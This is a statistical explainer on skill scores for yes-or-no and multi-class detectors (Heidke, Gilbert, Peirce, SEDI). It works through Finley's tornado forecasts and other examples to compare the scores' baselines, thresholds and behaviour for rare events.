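For any two-class table, chance produces a hit in a share sq of the cases, where s is the base rate and q the alarm rate, and a correct rejection in a share (1 − s)(1 − q). Writing C for the share correct and E for the share correct by chance,

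C = (a + d)/n

E = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

HSS = (C − E) / (1 − E)

Multiplying the top and bottom by n² and cancelling terms gives the version in most textbooks:

HSS = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (a + b)(b + d)]

For Finley's forecasts, the numerator is 2 × (28 × 2680 − 72 × 23) = 146,768 and the denominator is 51 × 2703 + 100 × 2752 = 413,053, which again gives a score of 0.355.

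The HSS is probably easiest to explain to a newcomer as the proportional reduction in errors compared with chance. Finley made 95 errors (72 false alarms and 23 misses), while the scattered alarms would have produced 147.4. His HSS is 1 − 95/147.4 = 0.355, so he avoided 35.5% of the errors expected by chance.

### What the values mean

A score of 1 means the detector made no errors. A score of 0 means it was right as often as it would be, on average, if its answers were shuffled at random among the cases, and a negative score means it was right less often than that. A detector that always or never sounds an alarm scores 0, because shuffling identical answers leaves them unchanged.

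The value of 0.355 means that Finley's forecasts achieved 35.5% of the possible improvement in accuracy over random chance. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* describes the score as a 36% improvement in accuracy compared with random chance, but accuracy rose by only 2%, from the 94.7% expected by chance to the 96.6% of forecasts that Finley got right.

Because of this, a detector can be right less often than another and still have a higher HSS. Murphy reproduces a table by the meteorologist H. H. Clayton of 154 forecasts from Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts in early 1889. Counting measurable precipitation as the event gives 22 hits, 16 false alarms, 10 misses and 106 correct rejections. Only 83% of these forecasts were correct. But precipitation was fairly common, so scattering the forecasts at random would have made only 65% of them correct, and the HSS is 0.52. The Blue Hill forecasters improved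 on chance by 18 of a possible 35 percentage points, compared with 2 of a possible 5 for Finley.

Negative scores are harder to interpret. Murphy and EUMeTrain both list the lower limit of the HSS as minus infinity, but in a two-class table the score cannot fall below −1, and it reaches −1 only when every answer is wrong and the event occurs in exactly half the cases. A forecaster who was wrong in all 2803 of Finley's cases would have scored −0.04, because issuing the same number of alarms at random would have been wrong almost as often. When the event is rare, a score just below zero can therefore come from a detector that is wrong every time.

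### How the score depends on H, F, the base rate and the alarm rate

The quantity ad − bc equals n²s(1 − s)(H − F), and the bottom of the textbook formula equals n²(s + q − 2sq). Substituting both gives

HSS = 2s(1 − s)(H − F) / (s + q − 2sq)

H − F is the Peirce skill score (PSS), so the HSS is the PSS multiplied by a factor that depends only on how common events and alarms are. For Finley's forecasts, the PSS is 0.523 and the factor is 0.68.

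If the detector reports the event exactly as often as it occurs, q = s, so the denominator becomes 2s(1 − s), the factor is 1, and the two scores are equal. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) note in *Equitability revisited* that the scores are also equal when s is one half, whatever the alarm rate. When the event occurs in fewer than half the cases, a skilled detector that raises too many alarms has an HSS below its PSS, and one that raises too few has an HSS above it.

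The alarm rate also limits the maximum HSS. Finley raised 100 alarms for 51 tornadoes, so at least 49 of them had to be wrong. If he had predicted every tornado, his HSS would have been 1 − 49/147.4 = 0.67. His PSS would have been 0.98, because 49 false alarms are few compared with 2752 tornado-free cases.

Removing alarms at random lowers the HSS of any detector with a positive HSS, and so does adding alarms at random. For example, cancelling each of Finley's alarms on a coin toss raises the factor from 0.68 to 1.01 but halves his PSS, so his HSS falls from 0.355 to 0.264.

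The HSS changes with the base rate even when the detector's H and F do not. With Finley's H and F, the HSS is 0.355 at his base rate of 1.8%, 0.578 at a base rate of 10%, and 0.523 at 50%. EUMeTrain therefore overstates the case when it says that Heidke scores "can safely be compared on different datasets" because the formula divides by the possible improvement.

### From Gilbert to Heidke and Cohen

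The correction for chance came from Gilbert's reply to Finley in September 1884. Gilbert first divided hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which he called the ratio of verification. For Finley it is 28/123, or 0.228. He saw that this ratio was unfair to forecasters of rare events, because the same table gives 0.966 if "no tornado" is the event. He therefore worked out how many hits would come from "random prognostication", (a + b)(a + c)/n, and removed them from the top and the bottom:

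Gilbert's score = (a − chance hits) / (a + b + c − chance hits)

For Finley's forecasts this is 26.2/121.2 = 0.216, whichever class is treated as the event. According to Murphy, Gilbert attributed the hits beyond chance to "skill in inference", which may be the first use of the word skill in forecast verification. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, points out that Gilbert's number of chance hits is what statisticians now call the expected count under independence. Gilbert used it two decades before Karl Pearson applied his chi-squared statistic to tables of this kind in 1904.

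Gilbert had corrected a ratio that leaves out correct rejections. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied the same correction to Finley's own measure, the share correct, removing the chance agreement from both classes, and obtained 0.355. This was the Heidke skill score, 38 years before Heidke. Doolittle did not recommend it, writing that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value". He thought Finley's real mistake was to average two unlike kinds of prediction, and that removing chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

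The objection is weaker than it sounds because, with the totals fixed, hits and correct rejections always exceed chance by the same number, 26.2 each for Finley. A large surplus of easy correct rejections therefore cannot make up for a shortage of hits. Doolittle was right, though, that a single number does not show how the errors divide into misses and false alarms.

P. Heidke published the score in 1926, in a paper on forecasts of strong winds for a storm warning service, and meteorologists have used his name for it ever since. Doolittle had arrived at it earlier, but Murphy, an authority on verification, did not learn this until he began his historical study in the 1990s.

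In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the same formula to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories, for example two readers who each accept or reject the same grant applications. His statistic, kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If one reader is the detector and the other is the reference, this is (C − E)/(1 − E), so software that computes kappa also computes the HSS.

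Exchanging the two readers leaves kappa unchanged. This suits Cohen's problem, in which neither reader has the correct answers. It is less clearly an advantage in forecasting, because someone who enters the table with forecasts and observations swapped will get the same HSS and can't detect the mistake from it. The same mistake would change the PSS, which for Finley's table falls from 0.523 to 0.271.

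### Gilbert's score is the Heidke score on another scale

Let x be the number of hits beyond chance and w the number of errors, b + c. The errors that chance would make are 2x + w, because Finley's real errors are fewer than the chance errors by x false alarms and x misses. The two scores are then

HSS = 2x / (2x + w)

Gilbert's score = x / (x + w)

and it follows that

Gilbert's score = HSS / (2 − HSS)

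For Finley's forecasts, Gilbert's score is 0.355/1.645 = 0.216. The Gilbert and Heidke scores are equal at 0 and at 1, and Gilbert's is closer to zero everywhere else. Both rise together, so they always rank detectors in the same order, and publishing both adds no information.

The conversion is useful for reading older papers. For example, Curtis obtained a Gilbert score of 0.14 for Finley's forecasts of June 1885, which corresponds to an HSS of 0.25. The conversion also shows that Gilbert's score cannot be lower than −1/3, since the HSS cannot be lower than −1. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores* incorrectly gives the minimum of Gilbert's score as −1, and Murphy incorrectly gives it as minus infinity.

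Like the HSS, Gilbert's score is easily mistaken for a percentage of correct forecasts. Halbert says that Finley's predictions were about 21–23% accurate by this measure. But 28% of Finley's alarms were correct, as were 96.6% of all his forecasts.

Correct rejections affect Gilbert's score even though d is missing from the formula as usually written, because the number of chance hits depends on n, which includes d. The Developmental Testbed Center says that they do not influence the score, and recommends it for rare events partly for that reason. If an analyst adds 10,000 quiet winter cases to Finley's table, the chance hits fall from 1.8 to 0.4, Gilbert's score rises from 0.216 to 0.225, and the HSS rises from 0.355 to 0.368. The effect is small because there were few chance hits to begin with. Dividing the districts into quarters has a much larger effect, lowering the HSS to 0.117, because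 it adds 300 false alarms.

### Equitability

The ratio of verification gives credit for hits that occur by chance, a defect that Gilbert partly recognised. Suppose an event occurs in half of all cases. Someone who raises the alarm at random in 90% of cases will score about 0.47, while a forecaster who raises it in only 10% of cases, and is right every time, will score 0.20. The HSS gives the guesser 0 on average and the forecaster 0.20.

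Gandin and Murphy gave a name to the property that prevents this in 1992. They called a score equitable if it met two requirements:

1. All random forecasters, including those who always give the same answer, receive the same expected score.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the four counts, and the weights do not depend on those counts except through the base rate.

Hogan and colleagues found that only the PSS, or a version of it rescaled by a factor that depends on the base rate or shifted by a constant, meets both requirements. The HSS meets only the first.

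We can prove the first requirement by first fixing the number of alarms. Random forecasts with that many alarms have an average PSS of zero. Since s and q are fixed, the same factor converts the PSS to the HSS for all of these forecasts, so their HSS also averages zero. This holds for every number of alarms, so it also holds for a random forecaster whose number of alarms varies by chance. The proof requires no minimum number of cases.

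The HSS fails the second requirement because the factor contains q, so the weights depend on how many alarms the detector raised. Hogan and colleagues argue that this requirement can be dropped. They found no strong reason for it in the original paper, and suspect that Gandin and Murphy included it mainly to make the mathematics manageable. The requirement also excludes scores that remain informative for very rare events. Under their definition, which keeps only the first requirement, the HSS is fully equitable.

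Gilbert's score is not equitable, although many meteorologists call it the "equitable threat score". The smallest useful example has four cases, two events and two alarms, and the alarms can be placed in six equally likely ways.

| Hits | Ways to place the alarms | HSS | Gilbert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 1/9 |

On Gilbert's scale, good luck raises a guesser's score more than bad luck lowers it, so guessing earns a positive score on average. This is because each additional hit adds more than the one before. If Finley's alarms are held at 100, turning one false alarm into a hit always adds 0.014 to the HSS, but on Gilbert's scale the third hit adds 0.007 and the fifty-first adds 0.015.

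The unevenness has little effect in samples of ordinary size. Hogan and colleagues found that the expected score for guessing falls below 0.01 with more than about 30 cases. For a guesser with Finley's alarm rate on Finley's cases, it is 0.0001. They call such scores "asymptotically equitable" because they meet the first requirement only as the sample grows without limit. Some other scores need far larger samples to come close to meeting it. The same guesser would average −0.14 on the odds ratio skill score, which Stephenson had described as equitable.

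The misleading name seems to have come from Fedor Mesinger. A reviewer told Hogan and colleagues that he introduced it at the US National Meteorological Center in 1991, after hearing a seminar by Gandin but before the full definition was in print. Mesinger and a co-author had noticed that the score gives zero to both constant forecasts, but the definition also covers random forecasts. Hogan and colleagues recommend the name "Gilbert skill score" instead.

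### The objection to a baseline that uses the detector's own alarm rate

Most criticism of the HSS comes from the debate over kappa. Two readers can agree on nearly everything and still receive a low kappa score, a problem known as the kappa paradox. Suppose two detectors each classify 900 of 1000 cases correctly. The first has 450 hits, 50 false alarms, 50 misses and 450 correct rejections, and scores 0.80. The second has 10 hits, 50 false alarms, 50 misses and 890 correct rejections, and scores 0.11.

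The low score is deserved here, because the second detector missed 50 of 60 events and 50 of its 60 alarms were false. It was still right in 90% of cases because 94% of them were non-events, and shuffling its alarms at random would have made it right in 89%. A detector can therefore have a high share correct and a low HSS, since the share correct includes agreement expected by chance and the HSS measures improvement over it.

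The objection is more serious when it concerns the alarm rate, q. Chance agreement depends on q, which the detector determines, so two detectors with different alarm rates have different baselines even when tested on the same cases. Imagine 100 days with two storms. One detector warns on 90 days, including both stormy ones, and is wrong on 88. The other warns on two days, misses both storms, and is wrong on four. The first scores 0.005 and the second −0.02. The first scores slightly higher despite making 22 times as many errors, because a detector that warns that often would be expected to make many errors by chance.

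The HSS compares a detector with random alarms issued at the detector's own rate, so a detector that never sounds the alarm is compared with another silent one and scores zero. Using the same baseline for every detector, such as random alarms at the base rate, would give credit for seldom sounding the alarm, which is the fault Gilbert complained of. On Finley's cases, such alarms would be right 96.43% of the time. Against this baseline, Finley's skill would be 0.05, while a forecaster who never mentioned tornadoes, and was therefore right 98.18% of the time, would have a skill of 0.49.

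Hogan and colleagues argue more generally that a score must give all guessers the same value, zero, or it will sometimes rank real forecasters incorrectly. If guessing at one alarm rate scores higher than guessing at another, a forecaster with a little skill who uses the lower-scoring rate can finish below a guesser who uses the higher-scoring one. That forecaster would do better by ignoring the weather maps and guessing at the higher-scoring rate.

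The two storm detectors remain a problem despite this reply. Both score close to zero, correctly, because neither placed its alarms much better or worse than chance would. But a user would care a great deal about the difference between 88 unnecessary warnings and two, which barely affects the HSS. Publishing the frequency bias next to the score would show this difference, since the bias is 45 for the first detector and 1 for the second. Hogan and colleagues also recommend at least two numbers, one for skill and one for bias, because no single number can describe a two-class table.

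Some critics of kappa would replace it with two counts of errors. The first is the number of errors that are unavoidable because the number of alarms differs from the number of events, and the second is the number that come from putting alarms in the wrong places. Finley issued 49 more alarms than there were tornadoes, so 49 of his 95 errors were of the first kind. The other 46 were his 23 misses and the 23 false alarms that he could have moved to cover them. The two counts are easy to understand and suggest what to fix, but they do not correct for chance agreement. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have made only 51 errors, against Finley's 95.

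The shuffled alarms are best treated as the zero point on a scale. They show what the table would look like if an alarm carried no information about the event. Another complaint is that this chance model is unrealistic, because no forecaster issues alarms at random. That doesn't matter here, because the HSS isn't meant to estimate how many of Finley's hits were lucky guesses.

### Other baselines

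Chance is a relatively easy baseline to beat, which EUMeTrain suggests may be part of the reason for the score's popularity. Hogan and colleagues calculate that random alarms would have had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁹ of doing at least as well as Finley. A skill score isn't needed to show that he was doing more than guessing, and it may be more useful to know whether he did better than some simple alternative.

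Any alternative forecast can take the place of chance in the skill formula. If its share correct is B, then

skill = (C − B) / (1 − B)

The Developmental Testbed Center's METplus software offers a modified HSS that lets the user choose the baseline. The result is no longer Cohen's kappa, and a score of zero means that the detector does as well as the chosen baseline.

Persistence, which predicts that whatever happened last time will happen again, is a common baseline in weather forecasting. The four counts do not record the order of the cases, so they are not enough to score it. The analyst must go back to the daily record, make the persistence forecasts, and count them in a separate contingency table. The invented year of rain forecasts described earlier, with 82 hits and 222 correct rejections in 365 days, has an HSS of 0.61. If repeating the previous day's weather had been right on 75%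 of those days, the skill over persistence would be only 0.33.

The third option is the long-run frequency of the event, or climatology. The HSS takes its base rate from the test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Clayton objected to this in 1889 and wanted the frequency from earlier years. Murphy agrees that the usual method underestimates skill. If a season has twice the normal number of tornadoes and a forecaster correctly raises twice as many alarms, the forecaster gets no credit for foreseeing the change, because the HSS is calculated with both rates taken as given.

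Using climatology as the baseline requires a long record of the event from before the test, covering the same districts and hours and using the same definition. It also requires a rule for turning a frequency into a yes or a no. The rule that is right most often is to always predict the more common class, which for tornadoes is no tornado. Against that baseline Finley's skill is (2708 − 2752)/51 = −0.86, although the same forecasts score 0.355 against chance. The negative value reflects counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Under that weighting, a forecaster should warn of a tornado only when one is more likely than not.

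A fairer climatological baseline would predict tornadoes in the districts and months where they had been most frequent. Halbert suggests building one from Finley's own tornado records of the 1880s, and suspects that Finley's forecasts would be comparable to it or slightly worse. This baseline would be a much harder test than chance, because a forecaster who never looked at a weather map and warned only in the most tornado-prone districts at the height of the season would probably have a positive HSS.

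## Choosing between the Heidke and Peirce scores when events are rare

Finley's tornado forecasts have a Peirce skill score (PSS, the hit probability H minus the false-alarm probability F) of 0.523 and a Heidke skill score (HSS) of 0.355. The two scores differ because he raised more alarms than there were tornadoes. When events are rare, the scores can differ enough to rank two detectors in opposite orders. Forecasters have argued for decades about which score to use.

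### What happens as correct rejections accumulate

Suppose the number of correct rejections, d, grows while the other three counts stay the same, as when an analyst adds quiet winter cases. F shrinks towards zero, so the PSS tends to H. Dividing the top and bottom of the HSS formula by d, and dropping the terms that vanish, leaves

HSS → 2a / (2a + b + c)

For Finley's forecasts, this is 56/151 = 0.371. In machine learning, the same quantity is called F1, the harmonic mean of recall (H) and precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

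| Correct rejections | PSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|
| 387 (difficult cases only, by Brooks's assumption) | 0.392 | 0.275 |
| 2680 (as Finley counted) | 0.523 | 0.355 |
| 12,680 (with 10,000 quiet cases) | 0.543 | 0.368 |
| Without limit | 0.549 | 0.371 |

Finley's table is close to both limits. The limit of the HSS depends on the number of false alarms, b, but the limit of the PSS does not.

In 1990 the severe-storm researchers Charles Doswell, Robert Davies-Jones and David Keller argued for the HSS on the grounds that, when correct rejections dominate, the PSS is little more than the hit probability, so a forecaster can raise it by warning too often. Finley's counts support their argument. Doubling his false alarms would barely have lowered his PSS, as noted earlier, but it would have cut his HSS from 0.355 to 0.23.

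Doswell and his colleagues called this a vulnerability to hedging, but Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, note that researchers have not agreed on what hedging means for yes-or-no forecasts. If it means switching forecasts at random, it does not help, because random extra warnings lower any positive PSS. Over-warning raises the score only if the forecaster knows which of the remaining cases are riskier than average. Ferro and Stephenson therefore discuss another meaning, in which a forecaster is told to warn above a certain probability but can score better by using a different threshold. Every score has some threshold that maximises it, so the dispute is about which threshold is sensible.

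### The alarm threshold that maximises each score

With s as the base rate and q as the alarm rate, the two scores are

PSS = (a/n − sq) / [s(1 − s)]

HSS = 2(a/n − sq) / (s + q − 2sq)

Consider one more warning, in a case where the event has probability p. It raises q by 1/n and, on average, raises a/n by p/n. The quantity a/n − sq therefore changes by (p − s)/n. The bottom of the PSS stays fixed, so the PSS rises whenever

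p > s

For the HSS, the top changes by 2(p − s)/n and the bottom by (1 − 2s)/n. A fraction rises if the ratio of the two changes is greater than the fraction itself, so for an event that occurs in fewer than half the cases, the HSS rises when

p > s + HSS(1 − 2s)/2

Another warning would have raised Finley's PSS if the chance of a tornado was above 1.8%, but his HSS only if it was above 18.9%. One extra hit therefore makes up for 54 extra false alarms in the PSS, but only about four in the HSS.

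The invented tornado index used earlier, with two bell curves fitted to Finley's H and F, shows how differently a forecaster can act under these incentives. The scores below are calculated from the unrounded counts.

| Warn if the chance of a tornado exceeds | Hits | False alarms | Misses | PSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (best HSS) | 20 | 28 | 31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 11% (Finley's threshold) | 28 | 72 | 23 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
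| 1.8% (best PSS) | 43 | 416 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The same forecaster, with the same information, would issue about 48 warnings to maximise the HSS and 459 to maximise the PSS. The HSS is highest at a threshold where misses and false alarms are about equally common. At the best PSS, the ratio of misses to false alarms equals the ratio of events to non-events, about 1 to 54.

A threshold also implies a view of costs. If a correct answer costs nothing, a warning is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. At a base rate of 2%, the PSS threshold is 2%, which implies that a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. The HSS threshold depends on the score that the forecaster has already achieved:

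| HSS at a base rate of 2% | Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

To maximize the HSS, a better forecaster has to set a higher probability threshold for issuing a warning. This is awkward because a tornado does the same damage whoever forecasts it.

The PSS has a different problem. The weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on how many easy cases are in the table. Adding 10,000 quiet winter cases to Finley's record lowers the base rate to 0.4%. He could then have raised his PSS by warning whenever the chance of a spring tornado was above 0.4%, although nothing about spring tornadoes or their victims had changed. The HSS threshold would have fallen only from 18.9% to 18.6%. Doswell and his colleagues were right that the PSS can encourage a great many warnings,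 but that is a fault only if a miss is much less than 54 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The case for the Peirce score: solar flares

Solar-flare forecasters have a practical reason to prefer the PSS. They wanted to compare methods that had been tested on different sets of sunspot regions, with different shares of flaring and quiet regions. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (Barnes, Leka and colleagues, 2016) reports on a workshop that tested many of the methods on common data, 12,965 daily observations from 2000 to 2005. Flares have classes C, M and X in order of increasing strength. A flare of C1 or above followed within 24 hours in 20.1% of cases. Within 12 hours, a flare of M1 or above followed in 3.1% of cases, and one of M5 or above in 0.7%.

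A detector with an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.1 would have a PSS of 0.70 on three data sets with these base rates, but its HSS would be 0.65, 0.29 and 0.09. Someone who saw only the Heidke scores might think they came from three detectors of very different quality. The low HSS does reflect a real problem, since about 95% of the alarms would be false at the lowest base rate. But a researcher comparing how well two methods separate flaring from quiet regions wants a score that doesn't depend on how many quiet regions each team included.

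According to Barnes and colleagues, this advantage holds only if the events and non-events in each data set come from the same populations. That condition can easily fail, as it did in their own data. One method made forecasts only for regions that had already produced at least ten flares. Restricting the comparison to such regions raised the base rate for C-class flares from 20% to 66%. The quiet regions that remained were no longer typical quiet regions, so even the PSS is not fully comparable between the full and restricted samples.

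Barnes and colleagues used two other scores for their main comparison. The Brier skill score evaluates probabilities directly, and the Appleman skill score measures improvement over always predicting the more common class. They found that the choice of score did not greatly change the ranking of the methods.

The PSS can be fairly high even when most alarms are false. *Performance of Major Flare Watches from the Max Millennium Program (2001–2010)* (Bloomfield, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) evaluated alerts that told observatories where to point their telescopes to catch an X-class flare. The programme issued alerts on 220 of 3407 days and caught 56% of the X-class flares. The target region produced such a flare on only 41 of the alert days (19%). The PSS was 0.500, slightly above the 0.488 for forecasts from the US Space Weather Prediction Center.

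If each day counts as one case, a PSS of 0.500 implies about 33 missed flare days, and the HSS is then about 0.25. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that extending each of the programme's 32 continuous alert periods by a day at the end would have caught no more X-class flares. On the same reconstructed table, those 32 wasted days would have lowered the PSS only to 0.49 and the HSS to 0.23. Starting each period a day earlier would have caught flares on 13 more days, raising the PSS to about 0.67 and the HSS to about 0.31. Both scores fall with the first change and rise with the second, but the PSS is much less sensitive to wasted days. That may suit this programme, because a false alarm wastes only a day of telescope time and large flares are scarce.

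### Why both scores shrink for ever rarer events

Adding quiet cases to a table makes an event rarer without making it harder to detect. Raising the threshold that defines the event, for example from 5 mm of rain to 20 mm, also makes it rarer, but the detector now has to pick out the extremes. Under ordinary conditions, the Heidke and Peirce scores both tend to zero as the threshold rises.

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, explain why. They assume that the hit probability falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer, and that the frequency bias, B, settles at some finite value. They knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit probability had been shown to do otherwise. For forecasts better than chance, the limits are

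PSS ≈ H

HSS ≈ 2H / (1 + B)

Both are proportional to H, so both vanish with it.

Their example is 6266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, from a Met Office model. They adjusted the alarm threshold so that the model predicted each level of rain as often as it occurred. For the heavier falls, H was roughly proportional to the base rate raised to the power 0.21. The power was 0.48 for persistence forecasts, which repeat the previous six hours, and is 1 for random forecasts. If H were exactly equal to these powers, then as the base rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, the model's H would fall from 0.62 to 0.23 and that of persistence from 0.33 to 0.04. PSS and HSS would fall in nearly the same way as H. Yet the model would go from catching about twice as many events as persistence to more than six times as many. A low PSS or HSS for an extreme event is therefore weak evidence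 that nobody can forecast it.

### The symmetric extremal dependence index

The extremal dependence indices measure how quickly the hit probability decays, rather than how high it is. Stephenson and colleagues proposed the first score of this family in 2008, but it ignored false alarms, and a forecaster could get a perfect score by always warning. Ferro and Stephenson replaced it with the symmetric extremal dependence index:

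SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

The numerator of the index is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, ad/bc, and the denominator keeps the index between −1 and 1. Random forecasts have H equal to F and score 0, and the index approaches 1 as a detector approaches perfection. The index uses only H and F, so like the PSS it stays the same when an analyst adds events or non-events without changing H or F.

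When the event is very rare and the detector reports it as often as it occurs, F is close to s, and the terms in 1 − F and 1 − H become negligible. If H is equal to s to the power k, the formula then reduces to

SEDI ≈ (1 − k) / (1 + k)

At Eskdalemuir this gives about 0.65 for the Met Office model and 0.35 for persistence, however rare the rain becomes.

Ferro and Stephenson advise analysts to recalibrate a detector before calculating SEDI, by moving its threshold until alarms and events are equally frequent. Otherwise, the value SEDI approaches as events become rarer may depend on how the frequency bias changes. Finley's raw H and F give an SEDI of 0.75, but he raised 100 alarms for 51 tornadoes. On the invented index, a threshold giving 51 alarms would have lowered SEDI to about 0.70. Recalibration hides the original frequency bias, so that bias belongs beside SEDI in the report.

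The index needs a large sample. It is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, so a detector that catches every event or none has no score. With only five events, a detector with an H of 0.3 has a 17% chance of missing them all. Like Gilbert's score, the index is equitable only in the limit of a large sample. It also does not measure how useful the warnings are. Its limit is the same for two detectors whose hit probabilities decay at the same rate, even if one always catches twice as many events as the other.

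### How evaluations of 2025 and 2026 choose

Several recent evaluations of rare weather rely mainly on the PSS. Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*, used it to evaluate predictions of rainfall totals over 1 to 24 hours, from the heaviest 5% to the heaviest 0.1%. They chose it because it is equitable and does not depend on the base rate. They put the HSS in an appendix. When they trained a network in the standard way to predict the heaviest 5%, its PSS peaked at a warning threshold of 0.05, as derived above. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the network missed most of the events.

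Pujol and colleagues also trained a network to maximise a smoothed version of the PSS. Nearly all its outputs were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. But this removes the graded probabilities needed by a user who weighs misses and false alarms differently. Training for the PSS also produced many more false alarms, which Pujol and colleagues accepted because they believed that missing heavy rain harms society much more than a false warning does. That is plausible, but the PSS implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm for the heaviest 5% of rainfall and 999 times as bad for the heaviest 0.1%, and they give no separate evidence for these ratios.

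Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, compared two ways of predicting whether wind speed or hourly rainfall will exceed a limit. One network was trained only on whether each observation exceeded the limit, while the other learned the whole distribution of wind speeds or rainfall amounts. They used the PSS as their main score for yes-or-no forecasts and reported the HSS as a complement, because they considered Heidke scores hard to compare across very different base rates. The second network scored higher on both at every limit tested, and its advantage in PSS grew as the events became rarer.

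The PSS of that second network rose steadily for rarer winds and stayed near 0.85 for rain one hour ahead. This was possible because Baggio and Muzy warned whenever the predicted probability exceeded the base rate, which lets the frequency bias grow without limit. In their simplified mathematical model, with equal amounts of predictable signal and unpredictable noise, this rule produces alarms in 17% of cases when the base rate is 1%, and in 10% when it is 0.1%. The bias therefore rises from 17 to 100 while the PSS improves. This is good discrimination, but few users would want 100 alarms for every event.

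Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, uses both scores for possibilistic forecasts. These give each outcome a degree of plausibility, and the degrees need not add up to 1, so a forecaster can express ignorance. Lawson reduces each forecast to its most plausible category of storm risk before scoring it. He uses the PSS for the yes-or-no question at each level of severity, because the higher levels are rare and the score does not depend on their frequency. He uses the HSS to summarize agreement across all the categories in a single number.

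### A rule for choosing

An analyst who knows how much loss a miss and a false alarm each cause should use those losses to set the threshold and compare detectors by their total loss. The analyst then doesn't need the PSS or the HSS to choose between detectors.

If the relative harm of misses and false alarms is unknown, the PSS is the better choice for comparing how well detectors discriminate on data sets with different base rates, provided that the events and non-events are similar in kind across the data sets. It also suits a warning service for which a miss is worse than a false alarm by roughly the ratio of non-events to events. The HSS is better for judging warnings issued on one set of cases, where people have to act on every alarm and false alarms are a substantial burden. The SEDI is more informative than either for studying how performance changes as the definition of an event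 becomes more extreme, if there are enough events and the analyst has recalibrated the detector.

If the detectors produce graded outputs, the analyst can avoid much of the dispute by setting each detector's threshold so that it raises as many alarms as there are events, which makes the PSS and HSS equal. Otherwise, the analyst should choose the score before tuning the threshold and publish the frequency bias with it. A detector tuned for the PSS will usually score poorly on the HSS, and vice versa, even when both versions use the same information.

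## Scoring a detector with more than two classes

Many detectors choose among three or more classes, such as rain, snow and dry weather. Their contingency table has a row for each class the detector can report and a column for each class in the reference, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal. The Heidke skill score (HSS) needs little change. With K classes, let qₖ be the share of cases in which the detector reports class k, and sₖ the share in which the reference records it. A random reshuffling of the answers would be right about class k in a share qₖsₖ of the cases, so with C as the share correct,

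E = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + q_K s_K

HSS = (C − E) / (1 − E)

With K = 2 this is the two-class score derived earlier. The following counts are invented.

| | Reference: A | Reference: B | Reference: C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: A | 50 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Detector: B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Detector: C | 5 | 10 | 80 | 95 |
| Total | 65 | 40 | 95 | 200 |

The detector is right in 150 of 200 cases, so C = 0.75. Because the row totals match the column totals here, E = 0.325² + 0.2² + 0.475² = 0.371. The HSS is therefore (0.75 − 0.371)/(1 − 0.371) = 0.602. The detector made 50 errors, compared with about 126 expected by chance. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) gives an equivalent formula for Cohen's kappa with any number of classes.

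The Peirce skill score (PSS) extends in the same way. EUMeTrain's *Contingency table scoring for more than two forecast categories* explains that it differs from the Heidke skill score only in the denominator, where the sum of the squared reference shares, sₖ², replaces E. In this example the two scores are equal because the detector reports each class exactly as often as it occurs.

### One class against the rest

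An analyst can score a detector on a single class by treating that class as the event and merging all the others into "no event". Doing this for each of three classes gives three two-class tables.

| Event | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | H | F | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 15 | 120 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
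| C | 80 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The detector misses half of the B cases, and half of its B reports are wrong, which the overall score of 0.602 does not show.

The overall HSS is the average of the three class scores, weighted by the number of errors chance would produce in each class's small table. Those numbers are 87.75, 64 and 99.75, or 251.5 in total, so B has about a quarter of the weight. Every wrong answer appears in two of the small tables. For example, a case of B that the detector calls A is a miss for B and a false alarm for A. The three tables therefore contain 100 errors, twice the real 50, and the overall HSS is 1 − 100/251.5 = 0.602. A plain average would give 0.577. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Multicategorical Forecasts* warns that splitting the table is not a valid way to calculate the HSS. That is true of any single small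 table and of the plain average, but the weighted average exactly equals the HSS of the full table.

A rare class has very little weight in the overall HSS. For example, another detector is tested on 98 cases of A, 4 of B and 98 of C. It correctly identifies 90 of the A cases and 90 of the C cases, but labels the other 8 A cases C and the other 8 C cases A. It never reports B, and labels two of the B cases A and the other two C. Its overall HSS is still 0.80.

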